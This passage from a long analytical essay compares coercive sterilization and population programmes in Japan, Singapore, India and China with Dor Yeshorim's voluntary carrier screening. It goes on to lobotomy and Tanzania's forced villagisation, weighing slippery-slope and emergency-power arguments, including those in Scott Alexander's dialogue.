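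According to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking state redress* (2024), the law allowed a doctor to sterilize people with certain hereditary conditions or leprosy, or people with an affected spouse or relative, if they and their spouses consented. For more serious conditions, a doctor could ask a regional board to order the operation. The patient could object to the board's decision and take the matter to court.

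The government soon widened the law. Amendments between 1949 and 1952 changed "may" to "must", so doctors who thought an operation necessary had to apply to the board. From 1952 the boards could also approve the sterilization of people whose mental illness or disability was not hereditary, if the person's legal protector agreed, even though the act's main justification did not apply to these patients.

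Officials weakened the safeguards further by writing to the regions. In 1953 the health ministry told governors that doctors could operate against a patient's will, and could use restraint, anaesthetics or deception where this was truly unavoidable. In 1954 another official complained that the regions were well behind the numbers in their plans. In 1957 a third official asked the regions to meet their targets, because they were performing fewer operations than the budget allowed. Board members who refused applications now made those targets harder to meet.

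The route that required consent protected people no better. One woman in the 2024 case had lost her hearing to illness at age three, and her husband had been deaf from birth. When she became pregnant in 1960, her mother took her to a hospital, where doctors treated the mother's consent as the couple's own, performed an abortion and sterilized her. Another claimant, who had cerebral palsy, was twelve or thirteen when doctors sterilized her in 1968 under the rules for non-hereditary conditions.

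The Japanese government estimates that doctors sterilized about 25,000 people before parliament removed the eugenic provisions in 1996. According to CathNews' *Japan's top court rules eugenics law unconstitutional* (2024), about 16,500 were sterilized by force and 8,500 consented, but lawyers believe that even those who consented were probably "de facto forced".

For years after 1996 the government refused compensation, arguing that the operations had been legal. In 2019 parliament offered each survivor 3.2 million yen without accepting liability. On 3 July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the law had been unconstitutional from the start, and that the state could not use a twenty-year time limit to avoid paying compensation.

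The judges also rejected consent as a defence. They held that even asking people to give up having children because the law classed them as inferior was an insult to their dignity, which implies that a better consent form would not have saved the law. They added that it was easy to imagine others pressuring people to agree, and that nothing in the act ensured that consent was free.

The Swedish inquiry had been wary of judging officials of the 1940s by the values of 2000. The Japanese judges did not have this difficulty, because Japan's constitution already required respect for the individual in 1948, and lawmakers could have compared the act's first article with it then.

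A compensation law followed within months of the ruling. It pays 15 million yen to each person sterilized and 5 million to eligible spouses, and covers bereaved families and people who had abortions under the act. The journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *旧優生保護法の補償審査、第20回部会で49件中23件を認定* that the authorities had received 2,847 claims and approved 2,061 by the end of September 2026. Of these approvals, 933 were for the full payment to people who had been sterilized, fewer than 4 per cent of the 25,000 sterilized.

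Many hospital records have disappeared, so a review panel accepts a claimant's account if it is plausible and not clearly unreasonable. On 22 October 2026 the panel approved 23 of 49 claims, rejected 18 and postponed the rest. The deadline for claims is January 2030. Only 42 people applied in September 2026.

### Singapore

Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, warned in his National Day speech in August 1983 that educated women were having too few children and the least educated were having the most. *Singapore: The Improbable Nation*, an unsigned online history, says he presented this as a genetic problem as well as a social one. openDemocracy's *Regulating sexual citizenship in Singapore* quotes the scholars Geraldine Heng and Janadas Devan on the government's reasoning, which was that a degree proved a woman had superior mental faculties that her children would inherit. But a degree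 also depends on schooling and family income. Galton had made the same mistake when he used a survey of Londoners' earnings to measure inherited worth.

Singapore's policy combined positive and negative eugenics. From 1984, the children of graduate mothers of three or more had priority in registering for primary school. Earlier rules had favoured the children of parents who were sterilized after their first or second child, according to AWARE (2010), a Singaporean women's group. Educated mothers also received tax relief, and a new government unit arranged social events and introductions for unmarried graduates.

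Singapore offered less-educated women S$10,000 if they were sterilized after their first or second child. According to TheHomeGround Asia's *Feminist flashpoints in Singapore*, the woman had to be under 30, she and her husband had to have no O-level passes (O-levels are school exams usually taken at sixteen), and together they had to earn less than S$1,500 a month. The state paid the money into her compulsory savings account, and it was often enough for the deposit on a small flat.

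Singapore's grant was milder than Sweden's conditions in that a couple who refused it were no worse off than before. But it was worth more than six months' income to every eligible couple, and the government offered it only to people who would find it hard to turn down. A woman sterilised at 25 could regret the operation for decades, even if the money was gone within a year. It is unclear how many women accepted, so the harm is hard to compare with that in Sweden or Japan.

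The policy angered many Singaporeans, and *Singapore: The Improbable Nation* says that it helped to reduce the ruling party's vote share in the 1984 election. Its effect is difficult to separate from other reasons for voting against the government, but ministers abandoned the school scheme in 1985, about a year after it began.

Voters corrected Singapore's policy much faster than Sweden's, probably because it affected different people. Every parent without a degree could see that their child now had lower priority for a school place. Sweden's early programme fell mainly on poor people and inmates, so most voters had little reason to notice it. Singapore's quick retreat is evidence that elections can stop a eugenic policy when it offends a large part of the electorate, but weaker evidence that they protect a small and despised group.

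### Dor Yeshorim

Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews, whose ancestors lived in central and eastern Europe, than among other people. Affected babies seem healthy for their first three to six months, then develop seizures and paralysis and die in early childhood. The disease is recessive, so two healthy carriers have a one-in-four chance in each pregnancy of having an affected child. Rabbi Yosef Ekstein lost four children to Tay-Sachs. In 1983 he founded Dor Yeshorim to prevent the disease among strictly Orthodox Jews, according to Chana's *Carrier screening*, a guide from a British Jewish charity.

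Marriages in these communities often begin with an introduction by families or a matchmaker, and Ekstein built the screening around this custom:

1. Dor Yeshorim tests young people, often at school, and gives each of them an anonymous number. It accepts only those who are unmarried, not engaged and not already tested elsewhere, as The Jewish Standard's *Screening Jewish genes* explains.
2. When two families are considering a match, they submit both numbers.
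3. If both people carry the same disease, Dor Yeshorim advises against the match. Otherwise it does not tell either of them whether they are carriers.

Each person can then marry someone else and have children. Nautilus' *Blessed by science* reports that the charity screens about 20,000 people a year at more than 400 schools. The charity has advised 4,200 couples not to marry, and most of them took the advice. A Brooklyn hospital ward for children with Tay-Sachs, which once had a waiting list, has closed.

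Hidabroot's *Jewish Dating*, an article on a religious outreach site, says that cases among Jews in the United States and Canada fell from about 40 a year to three, with none among the children of couples who used the service. Dor Yeshorim was not responsible for all of the wider fall, because carrier screening began in the 1970s, before the charity existed. Chana puts the number of cases before that screening at up to 60 a year. Earlier programmes helped the strictly Orthodox less, because many of them would not accept testing during pregnancy. The closed ward and the fall in cases in Hasidic communities are therefore better evidence of what the charity achieved.

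Avoiding marriages between carriers can also prevent Tay-Sachs, whereas sterilizing people with the disease would have had no effect because they die before they can have children. Suppose one person in 30 is a carrier. If people marry without regard to this, both partners will be carriers in one couple in 900, and one baby in 3,600 will have the disease. If the carriers in those couples instead marry non-carriers, the number of affected babies falls to zero in a single generation.

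The gene remains as common as before, and slightly more common than it would otherwise be, because copies are no longer lost through the deaths of affected children. *Science brings hope*, in the New Jersey Jewish News, makes the general point that screening does not remove a recessive gene from a population. Punnett, the Cambridge geneticist, had wanted to identify carriers and restrict their reproduction. Dor Yeshorim also identifies carriers, but only discourages them from marrying each other. The programme prevents a disease, but it does not advance the aim of eugenics if that aim is to improve a population's heredity.

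### Objections to Dor Yeshorim

Some critics nevertheless call the programme eugenics, or accuse Ekstein of "playing God". Religion News Service replies that nobody has to take the test, that people can get tested elsewhere, and that the charity is open about how it works. This answers a charge of legal compulsion, but social pressure is harder to rule out when a whole school takes the test and families expect a number before they will discuss a match.

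At least one dispute has arisen over such pressure. doc.surf's *Dor Yeshorim*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, recounts that critics in Britain accused the charity of circulating a rabbi's letter to persuade Jews that they had a religious duty to use its service. The same rabbi later signed a statement that people could take the test however they wished. Critics in Britain also called the fee, which is several hundred dollars in America, a "wedding tax".

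Other people object that Dor Yeshorim denies carriers information about their own bodies by not telling them their status. The secrecy protects families from stigma, but a carrier who later marries outside the system may not know that the partner needs a test. Some stigma also remains despite the secrecy. In 2012 a carrier complained in the *Jewish Chronicle* that one of the charity's organizers had implied there was something shameful about being a carrier.

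A more serious worry is that the list of diseases has grown to include Gaucher's disease and cystic fibrosis, which doctors can often manage with treatment. Desnick (2008), in a presentation on carrier screening, noted that some people with Gaucher's disease have mild symptoms or none. Breaking off a match to avoid such a disease is harder to justify than doing so to avoid Tay-Sachs. This is a small example of the expansion that the slippery-slope argument predicts, though the charity still only gives advice, which couples can ignore.

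### What separates Dor Yeshorim from the state programmes

The programmes differed more in what people were asked to give up, what happened to those who refused, and who was supposed to benefit than in whether there was a consent form. Democracy does not explain the difference either, since Sweden and Japan had elected parliaments throughout.

| | What a person gave up | What refusal could cost | Who was meant to benefit |
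|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | The ability to have children | Release, an abortion, aid or custody of a child | Mainly the public, and later the patient |
| Japan | The ability to have children | Often nothing, because a board could overrule it | The nation's heredity |
| Singapore | The ability to have children | S$10,000 | The nation's supply of talent |
| Dor Yeshorim | One possible marriage | Possible disapproval from families and matchmakers | The couple and their children |

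Someone who loses a match because of mistaken advice from Dor Yeshorim can still have a family, whereas a mistaken diagnosis in Sweden or Japan usually took away a person's chance of ever having children. Mistakes are also less likely with Tay-Sachs, because it has a known genetic cause and a reliable test. Desnick put the detection rate for Ashkenazi carriers at 99 per cent when testing for only three mutations. If the screening had failed, parents and doctors would have seen affected babies within a few years, whereas the Swedish Medical Board promised results in a couple of generations.

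One success is not enough to show which of these features mattered most, because Dor Yeshorim had all of them. It was also private, and it worked in a close community whose members already used matchmakers. A state programme with the same features might do equally well, and a private programme might do harm if it lacked them.

Sweden offers a better comparison, because the law stayed much the same while the practice changed. In 1942–55, 24 per cent of the sampled applications were voluntary, compared with 85 per cent in 1966–75. Both groups applied under the 1941 law, and the Medical Board did not revise its guidelines after 1947. By the later period, fewer applicants were inmates and more were women who had decided for themselves to have no more children. If a minister had said in each period that applicants consented voluntarily, the statement would have been false for most of them in 1942–55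 and true for most in 1966–75.

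## Population control in India and China

The governments of India and China wanted their people to have fewer children because they thought population growth was keeping their countries poor. Their aim differed from that of the eugenic programs in Sweden, Japan and Singapore, which tried to influence who had children, but officials used similar methods, including sterilization, numerical targets, and benefits that depended on consent.

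### Ehrlich's forecast

Paul Ehrlich (1932–2026) was a Stanford University biologist who studied butterflies. He and his wife, Anne, wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968) in the months after a visit to Delhi (Dorling, 2026, *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*). The book argued that the world's population was growing faster than its food supply, and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade. Demsas (2026) notes in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that governments adopted the policies Ehrlich wanted, although the mass starvation never happened.

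Ehrlich suggested sterilizing every Indian man with three or more children. In passages quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that the United States should have offered India helicopters, vehicles, surgical instruments and doctors for the purpose. He added, "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause." He also defended making population control a condition of food aid. He called population growth a cancer and argued that removing it would take "many apparently brutal and heartless decisions".

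Galton and Strode had promised that their schemes would be kind or careful. Ehrlich instead admitted that his proposals were cruel and argued that the alternative was worse, so listeners had to judge his forecast rather than his safeguards. He was not a eugenicist, and in *The Race Bomb* (1977) he argued against racial theories of intelligence.

Dorling writes that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged mass sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China, and that Ehrlich never expressed regret. In 2015 Ehrlich said his language would be "even more apocalyptic today".

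### India before the Emergency

India had made family planning official policy in 1952, sixteen years before Ehrlich's book. In its early years the programme relied on volunteers. Sreenivas's *Regulating Reproduction in the Era of the Planetary "Population Bomb"* describes a visit by one volunteer, S. K. Khan, to the village of Mahomedpur in June 1960. Khan could not hold a public meeting because of a rumour that the family planning people "would give injections and stop children being born completely". She tried to explain to the women what the programme stood for.

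The rumour was false in 1960, when Khan could have offered little more than foams, jellies and sponges. But over the next few years the intrauterine device (IUD) and surgical sterilization came into wide use. The government set numerical targets for contraception and paid both the people who accepted it and the "motivators" who persuaded them. The programme came to resemble the villagers' account of it more than Khan's.

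Foreign governments and institutions also pushed for population control. According to Astral Codex Ten, President Lyndon Johnson told India's prime minister that American aid depended on sterilizing large numbers of people, and the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations supplied much of the money. Johnson left office eight months after *The Population Bomb* appeared, so the book can have had little influence on his policy.

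The World Bank's role is less clear. Astral Codex Ten says the Bank, under Robert McNamara, made its support conditional on more sterilizations. The New York Sun's *Birth Control*, a review of Matthew Connelly's history of the population movement, says the Bank "pressed" India to sharply increase sterilizations and that McNamara in effect applauded the result. Either kind of pressure strengthened the Indian officials who already wanted a harsher programme.

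### The Emergency of 1975 to 1977

On 25 June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to an economic crisis. The reference publisher EBSCO adds that a court had convicted her of campaign fraud and many people were calling for her to resign. Her government cancelled elections, censored the press and arrested tens of thousands of people.

Sterilization became a central part of Indira Gandhi's campaign against poverty. Williams's *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* describes family planning under the Emergency as a "technocratic fix" for poverty. Gandhi's son Sanjay gave each state's chief minister a quota, and commissioners who did well received gold medals.

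An account quoted by Astral Codex Ten describes how officials filled the quotas. Government employees could lose pay and promotion until they had been sterilized or had persuaded a set number of other people to be sterilized. People needed a sterilization certificate to collect their salaries, renew a driving or rickshaw licence, or get free hospital treatment. Police also picked up poor men at railway stations and bus stops, regardless of age or marital status. Prisoners, hospital patients and people who slept on the pavement were easy to find and had little power to object.

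A judicial inquiry under J. C. Shah later collected the targets and results. India's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025) reproduces them, and these are some of the figures:

| | Target, 1975–76 | Performed, 1975–76 | Target, 1976–77 | Performed, 1976–77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | 175,000 | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 163,800 | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 |
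| Delhi | 11,200 | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 |
| Kerala | 148,400 | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 |
| **All India** | **2,485,000** | **2,624,755** | **4,255,500** | **8,132,209** |

Doctors in India performed between 8.1 and 10.8 million sterilizations during the Emergency. The total for the two years is nearly 10.8 million, but it includes some operations from the spring of 1975, before the Emergency began. Writers often give a total of about eight million for the whole Emergency, which is the figure for its second year alone.

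Nobody knows how many of these people agreed freely. In 2025 a member of parliament asked whether government records distinguished voluntary from coerced sterilizations, and the ministry gave only totals. Astral Codex Ten guesses that well under half were voluntary by a reasonable standard.

The Shah Commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilization and 548 complaints about operations on unmarried people. The complaints suggest that quotas distorted the programme, since operating on an old man or a childless bachelor counted fully towards the target but did little or nothing to limit families to two or three children. Japan's targets had put pressure on regional boards but had not affected ordinary people's wages.

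Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost it. Sterilization was a major grievance, though voters were also angry about the arrests and censorship. As in Singapore, an election stopped a policy that had offended a large part of the public, but Indians had to wait until the government chose to hold one.

Some Western observers regretted the backlash more than the coercion. A Washington Post article discussed by Astral Codex Ten warned that forced sterilization had probably set back efforts to contain India's population "by a generation". It treated villagers' fears as misinformation that the government needed to correct.

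Later governments shifted the focus of sterilization from men to women. India accounted for 37 per cent of the world's female sterilizations in 2011, according to an essay from the Association for Asian Studies. Officials also kept using mass sterilization camps. The Population Foundation of India (2014) investigated the deaths of sixteen young women after a camp in Bilaspur district.

### Song Jian and the one-child policy

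China, too, used coercion before its one-child policy began. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) describes the "later, longer, fewer" campaign of the 1970s, which required couples to marry late, wait at least four years between births, and stop at two children in cities or three in the countryside. Local workers kept records of women's contraceptive use and menstrual cycles, and harassed women who became pregnant without permission until they had abortions. During that decade the fertility rate fell from almost six children per woman to about 2.7.

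China's leaders wanted the birth rate lower still, and Song Jian gave them a scientific case for it. Song was a missile scientist trained in the Soviet Union and an expert in cybernetics, the study of how to control machines and other systems. According to Ridley's retelling of an account by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, Song went to Helsinki in 1978 for a conference on control theory and had a beer with a Dutch professor, Geert Jan Olsder. Olsder told him about *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, which had forecast that growing population and shrinking resources would cause a collapse.

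Control engineers describe a system with equations, choose a target, and calculate which inputs will reach it. For a missile, the input might be the angle of a fin. Song's group treated the number of births per woman as a similar input. They set an ideal population of 700 million or less by about 2080, and calculated that China could reach it only if women had close to one child each.

They also projected that China would otherwise have 4.3 billion people by 2080, assuming three births per woman. A rough calculation gives a similar number. Each generation replaces itself at about 2.1 births per woman, so at three births each generation is 3 ÷ 2.1, or about 1.43, times as large as the last. Over four generations, or about a century, China's initial population of nearly a billion would multiply by 1.43⁴, or about 4.2.

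The arithmetic was sound, but the result depended almost entirely on the assumption that fertility would stay constant for a hundred years. At 1.5 births per woman, close to China's rate in the 2010s, the population would fall to about a quarter of its starting size in four generations. Chinese fertility had just halved in a decade and was already below three, so a layman could have seen that the assumption was doubtful without checking any equations.

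Marketplace (2010) repeats Greenhalgh's report that Song "wowed" policy meetings with his computer projections. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Greenhalgh argued that Song persuaded China's leaders that his solution "was the only way out". Whyte and colleagues consider him less important. They point out that the leadership was already considering a one-child limit in 1978, and that his projections supplied a "purportedly scientific rationale". Song's influence may have been greatest in defeating milder plans. In 1979 Liang Zhongtang proposed a two-child limit, with late marriage and long gaps between births. Greenhalgh and the demographer John Bongaarts later found that this plan could have kept China's population below the official ceiling of 1.2 billion in 2000.

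### Enforcement and its costs

China's government introduced the one-child limit in 1979 and 1980. *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019) reports that couples who exceeded it could lose 10 to 20 per cent of their wages for 3 to 14 years, and that public schools could refuse the extra child. Rural families could be fined a large part of a year's income. In 1983, doctors performed 20.7 million sterilizations and 14.4 million abortions, and inserted 17.8 million IUDs.

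Resistance in the countryside led the government to relax the rule from 1984. Most rural couples could then have a second child if the first was a girl. But later in the decade the Party made local officials responsible for meeting birth targets. An official who missed the target could lose a promotion or his post, even if the local economy was thriving.

Many Chinese parents wanted a son, and a limit of one or two births gave them a reason to abort female fetuses. China ended up with many more boys than girls. It also has a rapidly ageing population, in which small generations of only children have to support much larger generations of retired people.

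### How many births did the policy prevent?

Chinese officials said that the one-child policy had prevented 400 million births. The number was based on a government study that drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and counted the gap between projected and actual births as 338 million births prevented. Officials later raised this to 400 million, and then moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which also gave the one-child policy credit for the birth control campaign of the 1970s.

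Whyte and colleagues called the claim "entirely bogus". They compared China with sixteen countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory limits on births. The average birth rate in those countries fell from about 36 per thousand to 22 by 1998. The official study had assumed that, without such limits, China's rate would still have been above 28 that year.

Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, then used the critics' own sixteen countries to estimate the effect, and got an even larger number than the government. The main estimates are not all of the same thing:

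| Source | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Government study | China's own trend, 1950–70 | 338 million fewer births by 1998, from all limits since 1970 |
| Goodkind | Vietnam | 360 million fewer people by 2015, from all limits |
| Goodkind | Sixteen countries | 520 million fewer people by 2015, about 400 million of them from the one-child programme |
| Gietel-Basten and colleagues | Weighted average of other countries | 85 million fewer people by 1979 from the 1970s campaign, and no significant effect from the one-child policy |

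The last estimate uses a "synthetic China", a mixture of countries weighted to resemble China before each policy began. The difference between real and synthetic China afterwards is the policy's estimated effect. In his *Formal comment* (2019), Goodkind objected that South Korea, whose economy was growing and whose birth rate was falling unusually fast, made up 75 per cent of the mixture for the one-child period.

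The disagreement is about what would have happened to fertility after 1979 without the stricter limit. Goodkind assumes that it would have risen back from 2.8 to 4 births per woman, because couples had postponed children they wanted and the break-up of collective farms made births harder to police. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, dismiss his projections as "spreadsheet demography", and few countries have seen a rebound of that size. Still, the one-child policy probably prevented some births, though many fewer than 400 million. Goodkind cites evidence that parents in areas with double the usual fines had 0.3 to 0.4 fewer children.

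Neither side's answer would justify the policy. If Gietel-Basten and colleagues are right, China could have had much the same population without the extra coercion. If Goodkind is right, the policy held down the population, but its value still depends on whether China needed to hold it down that much.

### The reversal

The founders of China's one-child policy described it as an emergency measure that would last about thirty years, but it lasted 35. The government relaxed it in 2013 and replaced it with a two-child limit on 1 January 2016.

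The Chinese government now pays people to have children. Since 2025 it has offered 3,600 yuan (about $530) a year for each child under three, and it has abolished fees for the final year of kindergarten. By August, more than 25 million young children had received the subsidy for 2026, according to Xinhua's *China to create more friendly environment for childbearing with better childcare services* (2026). On 14 September the health minister promised cheaper childcare near parents' homes and workplaces. Couples who decline these benefits lose only the money, but the state cannot undo the effect of its earlier policy on couples who wanted children and did not have them.

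### Scott Alexander's dialogue

Scott Alexander's 2023 dialogue on Astral Codex Ten uses the Indian campaign to test the argument from eugenics. Beroe, one of the speakers, proposes paying talented people to have more children, encouraging the use of gifted sperm donors and making contraception free. Adraste is glad that Beroe has not suggested paying poor people to be sterilized, as Singapore did, but still objects. She relies on the simplified story that Galton was gentle and only his followers turned to force, and would prefer that people not think about eugenics at all.

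Beroe replies that Osama bin Laden killed in the name of Islam, but that this is no reason to ban Islam. Adraste answers that people have to weigh each case. Banning Islam would violate religious freedom and achieve little, while the taboo on eugenics already exists and keeping it has almost no downside. Beroe says nobody can know the downside while the taboo prevents people from discussing the possible benefits of eugenics, which she thinks might include ending much of the world's poverty.

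This makes Adraste more worried, because sperm banks and free condoms would not produce such large gains quickly, so planners would want to go further. She argues that there is no reason to do eugenics if it isn't tempting, and that it is too dangerous if it is very tempting. She adds that she would oppose any other idea with a similar record.

Alexander then tells the story of Ehrlich and India, from which Beroe concludes that if forced sterilization discredits eugenics, it should discredit environmentalism ten times as much, since environmentalists supported the sterilization of ten times as many people. She still wants to save whales, but argues that Adraste's reasoning would condemn a movement that Adraste values. *ACX*, a summary on the discussion site The Motte, calls this the objection that Adraste's argument "proves too much".

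Adraste protests that protecting whales is plainly different from sterilizing Indians, and Beroe replies that a sperm bank is just as different from sterilizing asylum patients. But Adraste also wants to be able to refuse a kindly communist who asks for absolute power, because earlier dictators abused it. Beroe accepts this, saying that past atrocities cast "deontological shadows" that rightly make people wary of similar actions even when the case for them looks good. She asks only that the shadows rarely cover speech and opinion, because a society that cannot discuss an idea cannot correct its mistakes about it. Alexander says he agrees with her on this.

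In a footnote, a third speaker, Coria, defends Ehrlich. She says he had good reason to expect disaster, and that if he had been right, mass sterilization would have been the only way to prevent it. She adds that he took his case to governments, which may override people's rights in an emergency, as they did when they confined people to their homes during the coronavirus pandemic. In her view, the result was bad, but Ehrlich did nothing wrong and was "stupid but not evil".

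### Does the argument prove too much?

India gives Adraste better evidence of a slippery slope than Germany does. Prussia's voluntary sterilization law never took effect, but India's mild programme ran for more than twenty years and created the staff, targets and payments that officials used during the Emergency. Sreenivas calls the Emergency "a culmination of the logic" of those decades. China also ran voluntary campaigns in the 1950s and 1960s before it turned to compulsion.

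But a slippery-slope argument that cites India and China should also consider countries that lowered their birth rates without coercion. Whyte and colleagues note that China's neighbours with a Confucian tradition, including South Korea, reached very low birth rates through economic growth and voluntary campaigns. Thailand's fertility fell about as far as China's, also without compulsion. A rule against every population programme would have prevented the abuses in India and China, but it would also have denied contraception to many people elsewhere who wanted it.

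India's programme was older than Ehrlich's book and aimed mainly to reduce poverty, which weakens Beroe's reply that environmentalism caused the sterilizations. Her claim fits China better, because Song took his idea of a fixed limit to population from *The Limits to Growth*.

Even there, the environmental concern can be separated from the coercion. Ehrlich and John Holdren proposed in 1971 that

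I = P × A × T

where I is damage to the environment, P is population, A is consumption per person and T is the effect of technology. Dorling objects that A is total consumption divided by population, so P cancels out and only total consumption and technology matter. This does not make population irrelevant, because more people usually consume more in total. But the formula cannot tell a government whether to reduce births, consumption or pollution. The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *Why is it so Hard to Talk About Population?*, argues that climate scientists who recommended tackling population growth were "focusing on the wrong thing", since emissions come mostly from burning fossil fuels.

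Under the American sterilization laws, India's Emergency and China's one-child policy, the state decided who could have children, or how many, and gave officials power over people who disagreed. Such programmes are a narrower category than eugenics or environmentalism. Adraste can oppose them without opposing whale sanctuaries, so her argument need not apply to environmentalism as a whole.

This narrower rule would also leave Beroe free to open a sperm bank. It gives her more reason to be careful with free contraception, since she wants it partly to reduce births among people she considers less gifted. A clinic that helps women have the number of children they want succeeds when they are satisfied. If its purpose is to lower a group's birth rate, women who decline contraception count as failures, and its managers will be under pressure to reduce refusals, as managers in India were.

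### Was Ehrlich right on what he knew?

Coria's defence depends partly on the government being legitimate. Gandhi's government amended the constitution to take charge of family planning, but it had cancelled elections, censored the press and jailed its opponents. Indians voted it out when elections resumed. Ehrlich proposed using American aid as pressure to sterilize men who had no vote in the United States. Chinese couples could not reject the one-child policy in a free election.

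The defence also requires that the forecast, if true, would have justified the remedy. Ehrlich expected the great famines within about ten years. Most people who would be alive in 1978 had already been born when his book appeared, so sterilizing fathers could have done little to prevent them. If he was also trying to avert later famines, there was more time to try voluntary measures.

Critics made this case while India was still debating compulsion. *Compulsory Sterilization in India*, an article in the American Catholic magazine Commonweal, questioned whether India had given voluntary measures a fair chance, whether compulsion would work, and whether officials would apply it fairly. It cited research by Mahmood Mamdani on why large families made sense to poor Indians. None of these doubts depended on foreseeing the improved crops of the Green Revolution.

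Coria is right that Ehrlich's sincerity matters when people judge his character, but even a sincere forecaster has to consider how many things must be true before force is justified. Suppose there was an even chance that famine was coming, an even chance that voluntary measures would then fail to prevent it, and an even chance that compulsion would succeed where they failed. Compulsory sterilization would then have only a one in eight chance of saving anyone from famine, while the harm to the people sterilized would be certain.

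One reader of Astral Codex Ten drew a simpler rule from the history, that anyone who thinks saving the world requires serious violations of human rights is "probably wrong". Another replied that eugenics was common-sense morality for many people in the 1930s, so people relying on common sense may not recognize a violation at the time.

Alexander rejects Coria's conclusion but finds it hard to set a limit on a government's emergency powers that wouldn't abolish nearly all of them. Coria's comparison with the pandemic suggests one possible limit, based on whether a measure can be reversed. A government can end a quarantine if the forecast behind it proves wrong, but it usually cannot restore the fertility of someone it has sterilized.

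## Confident reforms outside reproduction: lobotomy, planned villages and smallpox

Every programme described so far tried to change who had children, or how many. They may have failed for reasons peculiar to reproduction, where mistakes are usually permanent. But if the limited-planner argument is right, and planners' ignorance and self-interest were to blame, other reforms should fail too. Lobotomy, Tanzania's planned villages and the campaign against smallpox help to test this. The first two failed and the third succeeded. Three cases are too few to give a failure rate, but the smallpox campaign shows that confident experts do not always fail.

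### Lobotomy

In November 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began treating mental illness by having a surgeon destroy tissue in patients' frontal lobes. He believed that this would remove diseased circuits and let the brain recover, according to The Varsity's *The Prize* (2010). Doctors listened to him because he had already invented a way to X-ray the brain's blood vessels.

Moniz published his first twenty lobotomy cases in 1936 and reported that fourteen patients had improved. He had followed the patients for only a few months and had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how many would have got better anyway. José Sobral Cid, the psychiatrist who had supplied the first patients, objected that they came back diminished. *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* raises the possibility of biased reporting, and notes that in 1937 Moniz called the procedure "a simple operation,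 always safe" without mentioning any adverse events.

In the United States, the neurologist Walter Freeman adopted a quicker method that an Italian psychiatrist had first used in 1937. Freeman put an instrument like an ice pick under the patient's eyelid and hammered it through the thin bone of the eye socket into the brain. The method required no neurosurgeon or operating room, so overcrowded state hospitals could afford it.

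Moniz shared the Nobel Prize in 1949. In his *Award ceremony speech*, the Swedish professor H. Olivecrona called lobotomy "one of the most important discoveries ever made in psychiatric therapy". He said most patients with depression or obsessions had recovered and could work, though the results were poorer in schizophrenia.

Olivecrona also acknowledged the operation's main fault, which was that it "without doubt" changed patients' personalities in the same way as a bullet wound or tumour in the frontal lobes. He thought this might matter little for complete invalids, but that doctors should choose other patients very strictly. This safeguard depended on doctors' restraint, and Freeman's method had greatly increased the number of doctors who could perform the operation.

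Olivecrona also counted easier nursing as a benefit, because hospitals could move even patients who had not recovered to a "quiet" ward. This meant that an injury counted as an improvement if it made the patient passive.

According to The Varsity, surgeons performed up to 100,000 lobotomies worldwide between 1930 and 1970. *Family influence and psychiatric care*, a history of mental hospitals in Devon, reports that more than 10,000 patients in England and Wales had the operation between 1942 and 1954. A study published in 1961 found that over 40 per cent of them had recovered or greatly improved, but according to the history, this figure is doubtful because the study came too early to measure long-term effects. The history also quotes the view that "every patient probably loses something by this operation".

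The Soviet Union banned lobotomy in 1950. Elsewhere, doctors largely gave it up after chlorpromazine, the first effective drug for schizophrenia, came into use in the 1950s. *The Legacy of Egas Moniz* attributes the operation's earlier popularity to the lack of a good alternative, and says critics attacked the weak evidence and doubtful consent. The Nobel Prize website's *Egas Moniz* also mentions the personality changes that followed the operation, but these alone cannot have been decisive, because the prize committee's speaker had already described them in 1949. Hospitals seem to have stopped mainly because they had another way to calm patients.

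Moniz's supporters could fairly say that asylums were full of desperate people whom nobody else could help. This was a reason to try something new, but it did not strengthen the evidence. An outsider could have seen in 1936 that Moniz had reported on only twenty patients and had followed them only briefly. By 1949, anyone who read the prize speech could have learned about the damage.

### Tanzania's planned villages

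When Tanzania became independent in 1961, about 11 million of its 12 million rural people lived scattered across the countryside. Its leader, Julius Nyerere, wanted them to move into villages. In 1962 he told parliament that without villages the country could not use tractors or provide schools, hospitals and clean water. He later called for *ujamaa* (Swahili for "familyhood") villages, whose members would farm partly in common and produce more with modern methods.

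Nyerere also gave an assurance that "socialist communities cannot be established by compulsion". The political scientist James C. Scott (1998) points out in *Seeing Like a State* that Nyerere qualified this at once, adding that the government might sometimes have to force farmers to grow a crop until they realized it was good for them.

Some Tanzanians had already started such villages themselves. From 1960, young activists in the remote south-west set up fifteen communal villages, and Nyerere praised one as a model. But when officials ordered each family to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers protested that the crop was hard work for no profit. The ruling party banned their association in 1968 and seized its property.

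In December 1973 Nyerere made village life compulsory. Planning teams had a day or less to design each village. Soldiers and militiamen moved people in trucks and burned many of their houses so they could not return. Officials said that only those who moved peacefully would receive famine relief. Nyerere was dismayed when he learned of the brutality, but he called it "absurd to pretend that these cases were typical".

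Scott estimates that the campaign moved at least 5 million people. The Citizen's *Nyerere's 'ujamaa' villages as economic development clusters* gives a figure of 8 million. *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 80 per cent of the rural population lived in registered villages by the end of 1976, that most people moved less than 8 kilometres, and that violent resistance was rare.

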